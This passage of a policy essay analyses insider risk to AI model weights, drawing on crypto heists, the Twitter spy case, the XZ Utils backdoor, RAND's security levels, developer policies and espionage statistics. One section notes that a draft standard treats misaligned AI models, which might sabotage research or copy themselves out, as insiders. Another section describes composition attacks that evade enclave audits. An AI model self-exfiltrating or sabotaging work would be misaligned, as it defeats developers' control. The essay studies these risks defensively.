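The most recent of the three operations was also the most elaborate. In the autumn of 2025, people presenting themselves as a trading firm approached contributors to Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange, at an industry conference. According to The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’*, they sought out Drift's people at conferences in several countries over the next six months, discussed trading strategies with them and deposited $1 million of their own money on the exchange. They appear to have infected contributors' devices through software they shared with them.

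Bloomberg Government's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reported that on 1 April 2026 the attackers took over the powers of Drift's Security Council, the small group with administrative control of the exchange, and drained about $280 million. The council had five signers. Rekt's *Drift Protocol* records that Drift had reduced the number of required approvals from three to two shortly before the theft. The theft was obvious at once, but Drift connected it with the trading firm only when investigators examined the affected devices and found that the firm had deleted its entire chat history. Drift (2026) says the security company Mandiant has since attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

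Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean operations at the security firm DTEX, told The Record that two of the three people fronting the trading firm apparently didn't know what they were involved in. This is an indirect example of RAND's point about false stories, since the organisers seem to have deceived their own recruits, who then deceived Drift.

As far as is known, the staff at Safe, Sky Mavis and Drift were deceived and took no bribes, so these thefts would not count towards total insider risk. They are good evidence that a capable attacker picks people for the power they hold and will spend months on them, but not that the same people would have accepted an open offer. A company that has lost its weights may not care much about the difference, but it affects the remedy. Better software and safer devices can defeat many deceptions, whereas a willing accomplice will help the attacker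 get round them.

### Recruits who agreed, and one who may have been a plant

Twitter is the best-documented case of a state corrupting a technology company's staff. Ahmad Abouammo managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent* describes how a Saudi official met Abouammo in London in late 2014 and gave him a watch that he later valued at $42,000. Two payments of $100,000 followed. After the London meeting, Abouammo began looking up private information about users, including a prominent critic of the Saudi royal family.

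Prosecutors say that Saudi Arabia also recruited Ali Alzabarah, a site reliability engineer who kept Twitter's systems running. A go-between phoned him in February 2015 and arranged a trip to Washington to meet the official. The Register (2019) reports that within a week of returning, he was extracting records, which came from more than 6,000 accounts. WNYC's *2 Former Twitter Employees Charged With Spying For Saudi Arabia* dates the access from 21 May to 18 November 2015, so it began about three months after the phone call. The New York Times reported that Twitter learned of the scheme at the end of that year from Western intelligence officials, not from its own monitoring. Alzabarah left the United States long before prosecutors brought charges in 2019.

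A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court overturned his conviction for falsifying a document, because prosecutors had tried him on that charge in the wrong state, according to the Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. His convictions for fraud and for acting as a foreign agent stand.

The Twitter case partly supports isolation. Twitter let Abouammo, a partnerships manager, look up dissidents' private details, and restricting such access would have given the Saudi official one fewer person to bribe. But the official also recruited Alzabarah, an engineer who could reach thousands of accounts. Tighter access rules would probably have left Alzabarah a useful target, since somebody has to keep the systems running.

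An attacker can become the trusted person instead of corrupting one, as happened with XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux. For years a single volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful work. Other accounts, which most observers believe belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was slow and pressed for a second maintainer. Jia Tan got the role and in February 2024 published a release containing a backdoor, a hidden way into the machines that ran it.

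RAND lists the incident among supply chain attacks, but it also resembles candidate placement. Jia Tan had the authority to publish the release, and the signature on it was genuine. Part of the malicious code appeared only in the packaged release and not in the public source, so a reviewer reading the source would have missed it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by chance in March 2024 while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. By then the release had reached only a few versions of Linux, mostly test versions. Nobody has reported a resulting theft or publicly established who Jia Tan was.

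An AI company would meet its engineers in person and check their identities, which Collin could not do, but hiring checks can fail. North Korea has placed thousands of technical workers in remote jobs at Western companies under false or borrowed identities, mostly to collect their salaries. The Hacker News (2026) reports new evidence that the organisers also recruit developers from Iran, Syria, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia, coach them through interviews and give them invented Western biographies. At least two Iranians received formal offers from US employers. These workers change jobs constantly, so they are unlikely to reach a role as trusted as controller. But a state willing to wait as long as Jia Tan did could use the same methods more selectively.

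### Small groups with no known betrayal

Some small groups have held critical power for years without any publicly known betrayal. One is the group that guards the root key of DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to the internet's address book so that a computer looking up a website can check that nobody has tampered with the answer. Each signature depends on one above it, and the chain ends at this single key.

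ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in secure devices at two sites in the United States. Fourteen volunteers from around the world, seven for each site, hold credentials needed to operate the devices, and at least three of a site's seven must attend whenever staff use the key. Seven more volunteers hold parts of a backup. ICANN publishes the volunteers' names and broadcasts the ceremonies where they meet. The system has run since 2010, and no one has publicly identified a traitor among the volunteers, which suggests that having a short, public list of powerful people is not enough to cause corruption.

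That is less reassuring than it sounds, because attackers may not have tried very hard. A forged root signature is awkward to use, since the attacker must also intercept the victim's traffic, and there are simpler ways to impersonate a website. A single volunteer also has little to sell, because the credentials are useless without two colleagues and entry to a guarded building. Whether an AI company could arrange its controllers in a similar way is a separate question.

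The sample is also tiny. Twenty-one people over 16 years make 336 person-years. When an event has not happened in n independent trials, statisticians use 3/n as a rough upper limit, at 95% confidence, on how likely it is in each one. Here that comes to about 0.9% per person per year. If ten controllers each had a 0.9% chance of enabling a theft in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be

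1 − (1 − 0.009)^10 ≈ 8.6%.

A developer facing those odds would expect to lose its weights about once every 12 years. The true risk may be a hundred times smaller, but the clean record is too short to distinguish between the two risks. The calculation also assumes that every betrayal becomes public, so the risk could be higher if some stay secret.

RAND gives good reasons to doubt that assumption. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the most capable states had never become public. RAND also cites Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought. For decades, the agencies read messages that dozens of countries had encrypted with the company's products. Throughout that time, a customer could have listed Crypto AG among suppliers with no known betrayal.

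The publicised failures are also a poor guide to how often small groups fail. Bybit, Ronin and Drift are famous because they lost enormous sums. Many other companies and projects rely on a few keyholders, and those that have had no trouble do not make the news. The thefts show that attackers can defeat a small group, but estimating how likely that is in any one year would require a count of all the companies and projects that rely on one.

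### Cryptocurrency pays out at once

A defender of isolation might reply that the cryptocurrency cases exaggerate the danger because stolen coins are already money. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* cites an estimate that the Bybit thieves laundered at least $160 million within 48 hours. Communications of the ACM reports that investigators and law enforcement had recovered or frozen only $40 million. Such large, quick payoffs help explain why North Korea, which is short of foreign currency, specialises in these thefts. The Record puts the country's takings from cryptocurrency firms at more than $2 billion in 2025 alone. Model weights, by contrast, bring in nothing until the thief finds a buyer or sets up the computers to run them, and they lose value as better models appear.

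This reply is convincing about criminal gangs. A gang that spends six months and a million dollars on an operation, as the attackers did at Drift, needs to be confident of a return. A buyer for a stolen model would be hard to find and might be an undercover police officer. Volunteers who hope to get rich should hesitate for the same reason.

It is much weaker against states. The Saudi official spent more than $200,000 on Abouammo for information that had no resale value, because the kingdom wanted to know about its critics. The Natanz operation was not meant to make money either. A government with its own data centres can start using a stolen model almost immediately, and may want it for military or intelligence work whose value it does not measure in money. According to RAND, states with established teams and tools pay far less for one more operation than the cost of building that capability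 would suggest. Still, the cryptocurrency record is weak evidence of how many governments would make this effort for weights, since almost all of it comes from one unusually poor and isolated country looking for revenue.

The comparison also leaves out how each kind of theft is discovered. Stolen coins are missing from the accounts, and even at Ronin, where nobody was tracking large withdrawals, a customer noticed in less than a week. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never find out unless the stolen model turns up somewhere. A controller considering an offer would therefore have less reason to expect immediate suspicion than a signer at an exchange, and could stay in the job afterwards. If the first leak goes unnoticed, the controller can supply the next model too, whereas stolen coins bring a single payment. This partly offsets the fact that weights go out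 of date.

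## What the RAND security levels assume about insiders

Hardware isolation is one of dozens of security measures in RAND's 2024 report, although people on both sides of the debate argue as if it determined the level of insider risk. It first appears at SL4, the fourth of five security levels. By then a company should already be screening its staff, monitoring how they use the weights and requiring two people to approve changes to sensitive code. RAND warns that effort spent defending against one kind of attack "does not compensate for gaps" in defending against another, and it gives human intelligence as one example.

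On this view, isolation can be well worth having, but a company still needs to be sure it can trust the people who control the isolated hardware. RAND is less clear about which employees should face the strictest checks, perhaps because it was writing before GPU enclaves were ready for routine use.

### How RAND arrived at the levels

RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights and sorted attackers into five classes by staff, budget and skill. They asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how likely each class was to succeed with each method in a single operation. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND revised the scores through further rounds of comments and in-person workshops, and published a rough average of the experts' opinions.

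The experts gave capable criminal groups a 60–80% chance of recruiting insiders through bribery or extortion, and the most capable states more than 80%. They gave criminals a 20% chance or less of successfully planting a job candidate, compared with 40–60% for ordinary state operations and more than 80% for top-priority ones.

For these figures, RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with only basic protections, not one that runs its models in enclaves. It counted an attack as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if more work remained. Opinions on human intelligence varied widely, and only two of the 32 people RAND interviewed were specialists in insider threats. The scores also don't account for how many employees have access, so they don't show whether bribery gets harder when there are fewer people to bribe.

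RAND's estimates of attackers' chances of success help explain the order of the security levels. RAND generally put a defence at the lowest level whose attackers had more than a 20% chance of carrying out the attack it guards against. Criminal syndicates exceed that threshold for bribery, and RAND's insider threat programme starts at SL3. Only states exceed it for pressure through investors or business partners, and investor vetting starts at SL4.

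RAND offers its lists of measures to inform a security team's decisions and describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A team may have good reasons to depart from them.

### What the five levels ask for

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The table shows the attacker each level should stop, the largest operation RAND had in mind, and the insiders a company at that level must withstand. RAND addresses insiders explicitly at SL2 and SL3. The insider entries for SL4 and SL5 follow from those attackers' ability to recruit insiders.

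| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of the operation | Insiders it has to withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | None; the company trusts its employees |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | None |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | A disgruntled employee, or a senior researcher with extensive access |
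| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Someone recruited in an ordinary intelligence operation |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Someone recruited in one of a state's few most important operations |

At SL2, a company keeps its weights on servers, records who uses them and may give access to the whole development team. Researchers may have made untracked copies on other servers, although the company has to search for copies that break the rules. RAND leaves insiders out of the SL2 threat model but calls them "one of the biggest risks" for a system at that level.

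SL3 is where RAND starts taking access away. Even authorised users may no longer read the weights in a way that makes copying trivial. They can use an interface that the security team has checked, run their own code on a server that strictly limits how much data comes out, or work freely on an isolated network in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND also limits the numbers:

- 100 people may run their own code on the output-limited servers.
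- 50 people may work directly with the weights on an isolated network.
- 20 people may make copies of the weights.

RAND's aim is that nobody on any of the three lists can take a usable copy of the model without help. Each authorised copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive. The lists add up to 170 people, but that isn't the number who could steal the model, partly because some people may be on more than one list.

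SL3 is mainly meant to stop insiders who act on their own initiative or are bribed by criminals. RAND assumes that an insider acting alone has far less money and technical skill than a criminal syndicate, but much better access. An insider recruited by an intelligence service has that access and the service's resources, so defending against one requires SL4 or SL5.

SL4 adds confidential computing, on three conditions:

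- The enclave must resist physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the enclave and stored only there.
- The enclave may run only "prespecified and audited signed code", which may output the model's responses but not the weights, the key or anything else.

In 2024 no GPU met RAND's condition on physical attacks, and that still seems to be true. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft standard for the highest level, notes that vendors of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against. A developer can therefore turn on isolation and still not meet RAND's definition of it.

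For controllers, the condition on signed code matters most. Someone has to specify, audit and sign the code, and RAND doesn't say who should do this or how many people should be able to. It does require two people to approve any update to sensitive code and security staff to review it, and SL4 adds a delay so that others can object. But even a careful auditor who checks each operation separately could miss "composition attacks", which combine several individually authorised operations to extract data. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current chips cannot prevent these attacks.

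Under SL4, companies should also treat important details of how they protect the weights as sensitive. This is in tension with Pattern Labs and Anthropic's suggestion that a developer could publish its enclave code. Their alternative, an outside audit, mostly avoids this problem if the auditors keep the code confidential.

At SL5, the weights must either stay on a completely isolated network or sit inside purpose-built hardware, which RAND expects companies to use for models in service. The design is based on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses secret keys without revealing them. The new device would hold the weights themselves and could run or fine-tune the model, but could not output the weights. The hardware would enforce this limit, so even a malicious program with a valid signature couldn't extract them.

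Such a device would remove much of the controllers' power. The company would instead have to trust the people who designed and built the device, and anyone who handled the weights before they went in. RAND expected training to take place on an isolated network, where some researchers would still need direct access. In 2024 it knew of no such device, and it left open whether one device should be able to copy weights to another. A company would want that function so it could expand its service quickly, but someone would then have the power to approve the copying.

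### Isolation as one of several layers

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It calls layers independent if each should still protect the weights even if all the others fail completely. When testers defeat one layer, the company should treat the whole system as having failed, even if the remaining layers would have stopped a real thief.

A thief who bribes a controller for the decryption key still needs the encrypted weights. SL4 addresses this risk with a demanding requirement that every copy of the weights stay in a protected environment whose physical connections limit outgoing data. Removing terabytes of encrypted files would therefore be difficult even for someone who had the key.

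The protection depends on who runs each layer. If the administrator who approves enclave software can also replace the network equipment, bribing that one person may defeat both layers. RAND defines independence as a property of the defences, so a company worried about insiders would also have to check that its staff are independent, for example by listing who can disable each layer and looking for anyone listed more than once.

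RAND's evidence does not show how much of the protection at SL4 comes from isolation and how much from controls on people. Its experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones provided the most protection. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, properly implemented, would be a major improvement. But nobody asked them to compare a company with enclaves and weak vetting to one with strong vetting and no enclaves, the comparison most useful to a company on a limited budget.

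### Does access have to fall to the low tens?

Experts disagreed in particular about how many people should have access. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the company cut the number aggressively, for example "to the low tens". Others thought so large a cut was unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20 fall between these views. RAND does not explain how it chose the figures, and it sets no lower ones for SL4 or SL5.

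The experts disagreed more about what it would take to stop states. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder the most capable states' top-priority operations. If the latter are right, limiting access to 20 people rather than 100 would do little to protect against those states.

RAND suggests that better interfaces could ease the conflict over how many people should have access, which favours isolation, at least for a finished model. But under isolation, the number of people who can change the enclave code matters more than the number who can read the weights. A company might reduce the number of people who can read the weights to zero while 60 engineers can still change the code. It would formally satisfy even the strictest of RAND's experts. RAND requires a second person to approve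 each code change, but none of its three limits restricts how many engineers may make or approve changes. The argument for keeping access in the low tens would seem to apply to these engineers too, since an outsider could approach any of them.

### Who has direct access once the weights are hidden?

RAND's insider threat programme at SL4 has two tiers. The general tier covers every employee who can use internal resources such as the network or the codebase, and follows the policy the US government requires for handling classified information. The stricter tier covers people with "direct access to the weights". RAND models it on the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US Department of Defense runs for people who work with nuclear weapons, and adds some monitoring of employees and, if possible, support from counterintelligence agencies.

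Read literally, the stricter tier leaves out most controllers. An engineer who writes enclave code has access to the codebase, which puts them in the general tier with most of the technical staff. A policy administrator may never have opened a weights file. If a company has isolated everything, the stricter tier might contain nobody. If it still trains models on an isolated network, the tier would contain the researchers who work there, in a guarded room with restrictions on what they can carry out, but not the person who signs the code for every server.

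Elsewhere RAND uses broader language. At SL2 it defines a sensitive interaction as direct access to the weights, access to code that can reach them, or access to "any code or configuration files that affect the security of the system". A key release policy falls into the last category. At SL3 RAND applies its approval and review rules to anyone who edits the code of the interface to the weights. It also asks for regular, extensive screening of employees with access to the weights "or any sensitive systems". The levels are cumulative, so these rules also apply at SL4.

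RAND's two-person approval, security reviews and screening do cover controllers, but it is unclear whether controllers also belong in the strictest programme. The programme's purpose suggests they do, because a company most needs to be sure of the people who could cause it to lose the model, and after isolation those are mainly the controllers. RAND may not have noticed the difference, because in 2024 most people who could take the weights could also read them.

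Using the SL2 definition to decide who belongs in the strictest tier could make that tier too large. Hundreds of engineers may work on code and configuration that affect security, such as login systems, network settings and drivers. Putting all of them through a programme designed for nuclear weapons would be expensive and would give up the main advantage, which is having a small group to watch. A better test would be whether someone could get the weights or their key out of the enclave with the help of at most one colleague. This would include code authors, signers and policy administrators, even where two-person approval stops them acting alone, but leave out most other engineers.

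### How the 2026 draft standard draws the line

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is its first attempt at a detailed standard. Security staff from several AI companies contributed to it. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, with a note that acknowledgment does not imply endorsement.

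Thiergart and colleagues propose that a company give every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on access to the most capable models and to "security-critical infrastructure". Including infrastructure closes much of the gap in RAND's wording. A key management system or a signing service is plainly critical to security, so the people who run it could not be classed with ordinary staff just because they never see the weights.

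It is less certain whether they would reach the top tier. Thiergart and colleagues say that tier is for "compartmented weight custodian roles", and leave the exact definitions and borderline cases to a separate document. A policy administrator who controls the decryption key sounds like a custodian. An engineer who writes the program that uses the key could also leak it, but might not count as one. The engineer's tier determines how thoroughly the company checks and monitors them.

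The draft keeps RAND's combination of technical barriers and controls on people. Only tested and signed code may run where the weights are, and nobody may write or try out code there interactively. Thiergart and colleagues still want two people to authorise critical operations on the weights and the keys that protect them, partly because they doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out the most capable states.

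The draft also treats misaligned or compromised AI models as a distinct kind of insider threat, since a model might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the company. It has no defences specific to this threat yet. The problem would be particularly awkward if a company used AI models to write or review its enclave code. The company could restrict what a model is able to change, but it couldn't run a background check on the model as it would on an employee.

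### Which insiders companies promise to stop

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which insiders its security commitments exclude. Its ASL-3 Security Standard is the set of protections it adopted for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In a policy dated May 2025, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, corporate spies and its own employees. A footnote limited the promise about employees to "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and insiders compromised by a state.

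"Sophisticated" here describes a person's access, not their skill. On an ordinary reading, host administrators and most controllers would count as sophisticated. An engineer who only writes enclave code and never touches the machines that run it is harder to place, much as in RAND's two tiers. Broadly, Anthropic promised to stop the employees who would lose access under isolation anyway, but made no such promise about most of those who could still take the weights afterwards.

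Anthropic's ASL-3 standard differs sharply from RAND's SL3 on insiders, despite the similar names. RAND's example of an insider SL3 should stop is a senior research team member with significant access to sensitive resources. ASL-3 excludes that researcher from its scope if they can even request access to a system that processes weights.

Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It was concerned that large numbers of people would get dangerous help from a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably bypasses a model's safeguards, than through theft. It added that the "relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk.

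This is a reasonable argument about which route to mass misuse is more likely, but it is weaker as an argument about theft because it assumes that a small number of people poses a small risk, which critics of isolation dispute. It also applies less well to a model that a state wants for speeding up its own AI research, since the state would need only one copy and would have no interest in distributing it.

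A company can still guard against these insiders when its public promise leaves them out. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans to require approval from several people for access to weights, make code review compulsory for production systems, and replace permanent access with temporary permissions. It said many of its planned security measures were already in place. Measures like these three constrain controllers most directly, though Anthropic did not promise that they would stop a determined one.

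Whether "insider" includes people at other companies is also disputed. A critic argued in the online post *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security* that staff at the cloud companies running Anthropic's models might be able to steal the weights. According to the critic, Jason Clinton replied that the May 2025 change addressed the concern. The critic took this to mean that Anthropic counts cloud employees as insiders and cloud executives as sophisticated insiders, whom the standard excludes. RAND instead requires, from SL3 upwards, that a supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material be as secure as the AI company itself. Isolation would help more here than almost anywhere else because the cloud company's staff operate the machines.

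The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. The policy does not redefine which insiders those protections cover, so the 2025 exclusion appears to still apply. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic also plans to collect logs of all critical development work and use AI systems to search them for signs of trouble, including worrying behaviour by insiders.

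Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks developers should have security roughly in line with SL4 and be able to show that even "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. It wants these controls to apply to everyone up to the chief executive and the most privileged engineers, which includes controllers. But this recommendation is mostly about employees misusing or altering a model inside the company, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

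Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had previously committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that the world could become less safe if one company paused while less careful competitors continued. Under this new approach, its strongest statement about privileged insiders is a recommendation.

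The highest security level in Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework did not sort insiders in this way. It would keep the weights out of reach even of people acting together. Taken at face value, it covers controllers, including two who collude. Google's own chips could not yet support this level in October 2025.

Public estimates of which security levels AI companies have reached are vague. RAND wrote in 2024 that many organisations had already adopted many of its measures, especially those at the lower levels, but that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force's undated page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at leading AI companies does not reach SL5, but does not say which level it reaches. The group thinks that, without a change of course, AI will probably be automating its own research before any company reaches SL5.

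## Whether risk follows the number of people or the attacker's effort

Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access to the weights to the low tens of people, while others doubted that so large a cut was worthwhile. A simple probability model shows how they could both be right, because they may have had different insiders in mind. A company should expect more insiders to act on their own initiative when more people can copy the weights. The number recruited by an outsider depends more on how many people the outsider tries to recruit.

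The probabilities in the model are invented. They show how the answer changes with the assumptions, not how likely a theft is.

### If people turn on their own

Suppose that 100 employees can copy a company's weights. Isolation would take that ability from 95 of them, the readers, and leave it with five controllers. Each person has a probability p of enabling a theft in a given year, and nobody's decision affects anyone else's. The chance that all N people stay honest is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one insider is

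1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 0.5%, the total risk is about 39% with 100 people and about 2.5% with only the five controllers, so isolation makes a theft roughly 16 times less likely.

The controllers might become more likely to turn once outsiders focus on them. But each of the five would need a 9.5% chance of turning, about 19 times the starting 0.5%, to bring the total risk back to the original 39%. Even if each person's chance rose tenfold, to 5%, the total would be about 23%, still below the original.

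### If an outsider makes a fixed number of approaches

A determined outsider could cause an increase large enough to cancel the benefit. Suppose that nobody volunteers, but an intelligence service can afford to approach five employees a year and each approach has a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^5 ≈ 9.6%.

The number of people with access does not appear in this formula. Before isolation, the service approaches five out of 100 people, so each employee has a 5% chance of being approached and a 0.1% chance of being recruited. After isolation, it approaches all five controllers, and each has a 2% chance of being recruited. The group is 20 times smaller, but each member is 20 times more likely to be recruited, so the company's overall risk is unchanged.

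This holds as long as the group is at least as large as the number of approaches. In this model, cutting access from 100 people to 20 would not lower the risk. Cutting it to two would lower the risk to about 4%, unless the service used the effort it saved to make those two people better offers.

It also assumes that controllers are as easy to recruit as readers. They may be harder to recruit, because planting malicious code is a more serious request than copying a file. If each approach to a controller had a 1% chance of success, the total would fall to 4.9%. If the service made larger offers and doubled its success rate to 4%, the total would rise to 18.5%, and isolation would make the company less safe.

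Most companies have to worry about both kinds of insider. If each of N people volunteers with probability v, and an outsider makes k approaches that each succeed with probability r, the total risk is

1 − (1 − v)^N × (1 − r)^k.

The table gives the result for several combinations.

| Who might turn | 100 people with access | Five controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers only, 0.5% each | 39% | 2.5% |
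| Recruits only, five approaches at 2% each | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Both of the above | 45% | 12% |
| The same recruits, with rarer volunteers (0.01% each) | 10.5% | 9.7% |

The last two rows differ only in how common volunteers are, but isolation removes almost three quarters of the risk in one and less than a tenth in the other. The dispute about isolation is therefore largely about the mix of volunteers and recruits.

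A security team may also go wrong by guessing these probabilities directly. In a worked example in *Insider threat modeling* (2019), a defender first guesses how likely an insider attack is under each of several defences, such as random audits or staff training. The defender then estimates the same probabilities by modelling what the attacker wants and believes, using 1,000 simulated samples to allow for uncertainty about both. The second estimates are quite different and lead to a different choice of defence. A company considering isolation should likewise ask what an attacker would do once the readers were no longer useful, and not assume that controllers will stay as trustworthy as they have been.

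### If the attacker can search for the weakest person

The calculation with five approaches understates the benefit of isolation because it treats everyone as equally easy to recruit. A large group gives an attacker more people to choose from, and some of them will be in debt, angry with their manager or sympathetic to the attacker's cause.

Suppose that one employee in 20 is vulnerable in this way and would accept an approach with probability 20%, while everyone else would accept with probability 1%. The average is still about 2%. A workforce of 100 then contains five vulnerable people. If the intelligence service can identify them and approaches only those five, it has a 67% chance of recruiting at least one. If five controllers were chosen at random from the same workforce, there would be a 77% chance that none of them was vulnerable, and the service's overall chance of recruiting at least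 one of the five would be about 9%.

Searching for people to recruit has become easier. INSA, an American association for the intelligence industry, wrote in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party had infiltrated government and commercial databases to collect people's financial, medical, legal and social media records. An intelligence service with such data could look for debts or illnesses across a whole research department before contacting anyone.

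An attacker can also approach many people at once with little effort. MITRE, an American research organisation, describes a 2020 experiment in *Economic Espionage*. Its psychologists sent LinkedIn messages from a supposed recruiter with foreign ties to 300 randomly chosen employees of one medium-sized company. They based the three increasingly explicit messages on ones that foreign adversaries had used. The experiment studied why employees fail to report such contacts, but it also shows that an attacker can approach far more than five people. If each of 300 people had only a 0.1% chance of eventually agreeing, the attacker would have a 26% chance of recruiting at least one. With five people, the chance would be 0.5%.

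However, an attacker can study five controllers far more closely than 300 employees, and can create a vulnerability where none exists. In an example from RAND, the attacker persuades someone to break a minor rule and then threatens to report it, a tactic that would work on a person with no debts or grievances. Isolation helps less against attackers who have time to create a weakness than against those who depend on finding one.

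### Americans who spied

Nobody has enough cases of stolen weights to measure the mix of volunteers and recruits. The best substitute is probably a database of American spies kept by PERSEREC, a personnel security research centre in the US Department of Defense. Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017) used it to study 209 people. Most had been convicted of espionage or a related offence. The rest included people with clear evidence against them who defected, died or received immunity before a trial. Herbig counted both failed and successful attempts, and grouped people by when they began.

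| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| Recruited by family or a friend | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| Main motive was money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive was loyalty to another country or cause | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Main motive was a grievance | 17% | 7% | 15% |
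| Main motive was coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Over the whole period, 58% of spies whose route into spying is known volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 28%, and relatives or friends recruited the other 14%. Fewer than a third of the known cases therefore began with a foreign agent picking out a valuable employee, though this was more common early in the Cold War.

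These shares give a rough estimate of what isolation might achieve. Suppose the same mix applied to model weights, and a company cut access from 100 people to five. If the risk from volunteers fell by 95% and the risk from all recruits stayed the same, the total risk would fall by about 55%. If the risk from people recruited by friends and relatives also fell by 95%, and only the risk from those recruited by foreign services stayed the same, the total would fall by about 69%. Both would be large improvements, but much smaller than the sixteenfold reduction that comes from ignoring recruits.

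The motives give some support to each side. Money was the main motive for just over a third of the latest group, so high pay for controllers would address only part of the problem. Of the 50 people in that group whose payments are known, 34 received nothing, some because they were caught before they were paid and others because they never asked for money. The difficulty of finding a buyer may not deter an employee who wants to make a model's weights public or help another country.

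Coercion was the main motive for only five of the 209, and all five began before 1980. That is reassuring, but the sample consists of American citizens, most of whom began spying inside the United States. Controllers with relatives living under a hostile government could be much easier to threaten. The count may also be too low, because people who give in to a threat have a strong reason never to mention it.

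The database also suggests that 0.5% a year is far too high for an ordinary employee. At least 37 of the 67 people in the latest group held a security clearance when they began spying, or about 1.4 a year. Well over a million Americans held clearances throughout that period, so each year fewer than 1.5 in a million began spying and were later identified. At that rate, a company with 100 people who can read its weights would have less than a 1 in 7,000 chance of losing them to one of those people in any year.

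The real rate for AI companies is presumably higher, since most of their staff have not been vetted for a government clearance and few cleared people handle anything as valuable. But the 0.01% in the last row of the earlier table is about 70 times the known rate for clearance holders, and even at that rate recruits made up nearly all of the risk. Averages over a million people are also a poor guide to a company that an intelligence service has singled out. The more a state wants one company's weights, the larger the share of that company's risk that should come from recruits.

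### How long people work before they turn

A person who takes a job in order to steal is a different problem from a trusted employee who later decides to. Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) looked for this difference in *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, a study of 83 cases in which people removed material from the US Defense Department without permission. The sample overlaps with Herbig's, but it covers only people arrested after November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017. It also includes some who kept the material and never tried to pass it on.

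In 74 of the 83 cases, Jaros and colleagues found no evidence that the person had chosen the job or career in order to steal. In the other nine, the person had, for example by turning down promotions to keep their access. A setback at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a clearance, contributed to the decision of twenty people. The median age when people began was 35. Spies have been starting later in life. In Herbig's latest group, 51% were 40 or older when they began, compared with 24% in each of the earlier groups.

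Ages are only a rough guide to time in a post, but they fit the view that most insiders turn well into their working lives. In the model, this means p changes over time. A company that picks its five most dependable engineers as controllers may start with a p well below average, then lose that advantage as their debts, grievances and loyalties change.

The nine who planned ahead are closer to the fixed-effort attacker. If fewer jobs are useful, a state choosing where its agent should apply can just target those jobs, although the agent may have a harder time getting one.

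Jaros and colleagues also found more volunteers than recruits. They counted 47 people who had offered material and 24 who had been approached. Undercover investigators or informants had contact with 28, and seven people fitted none of these categories. The categories overlap because one person could volunteer to a foreign embassy and later deal with an undercover agent posing as its representative.

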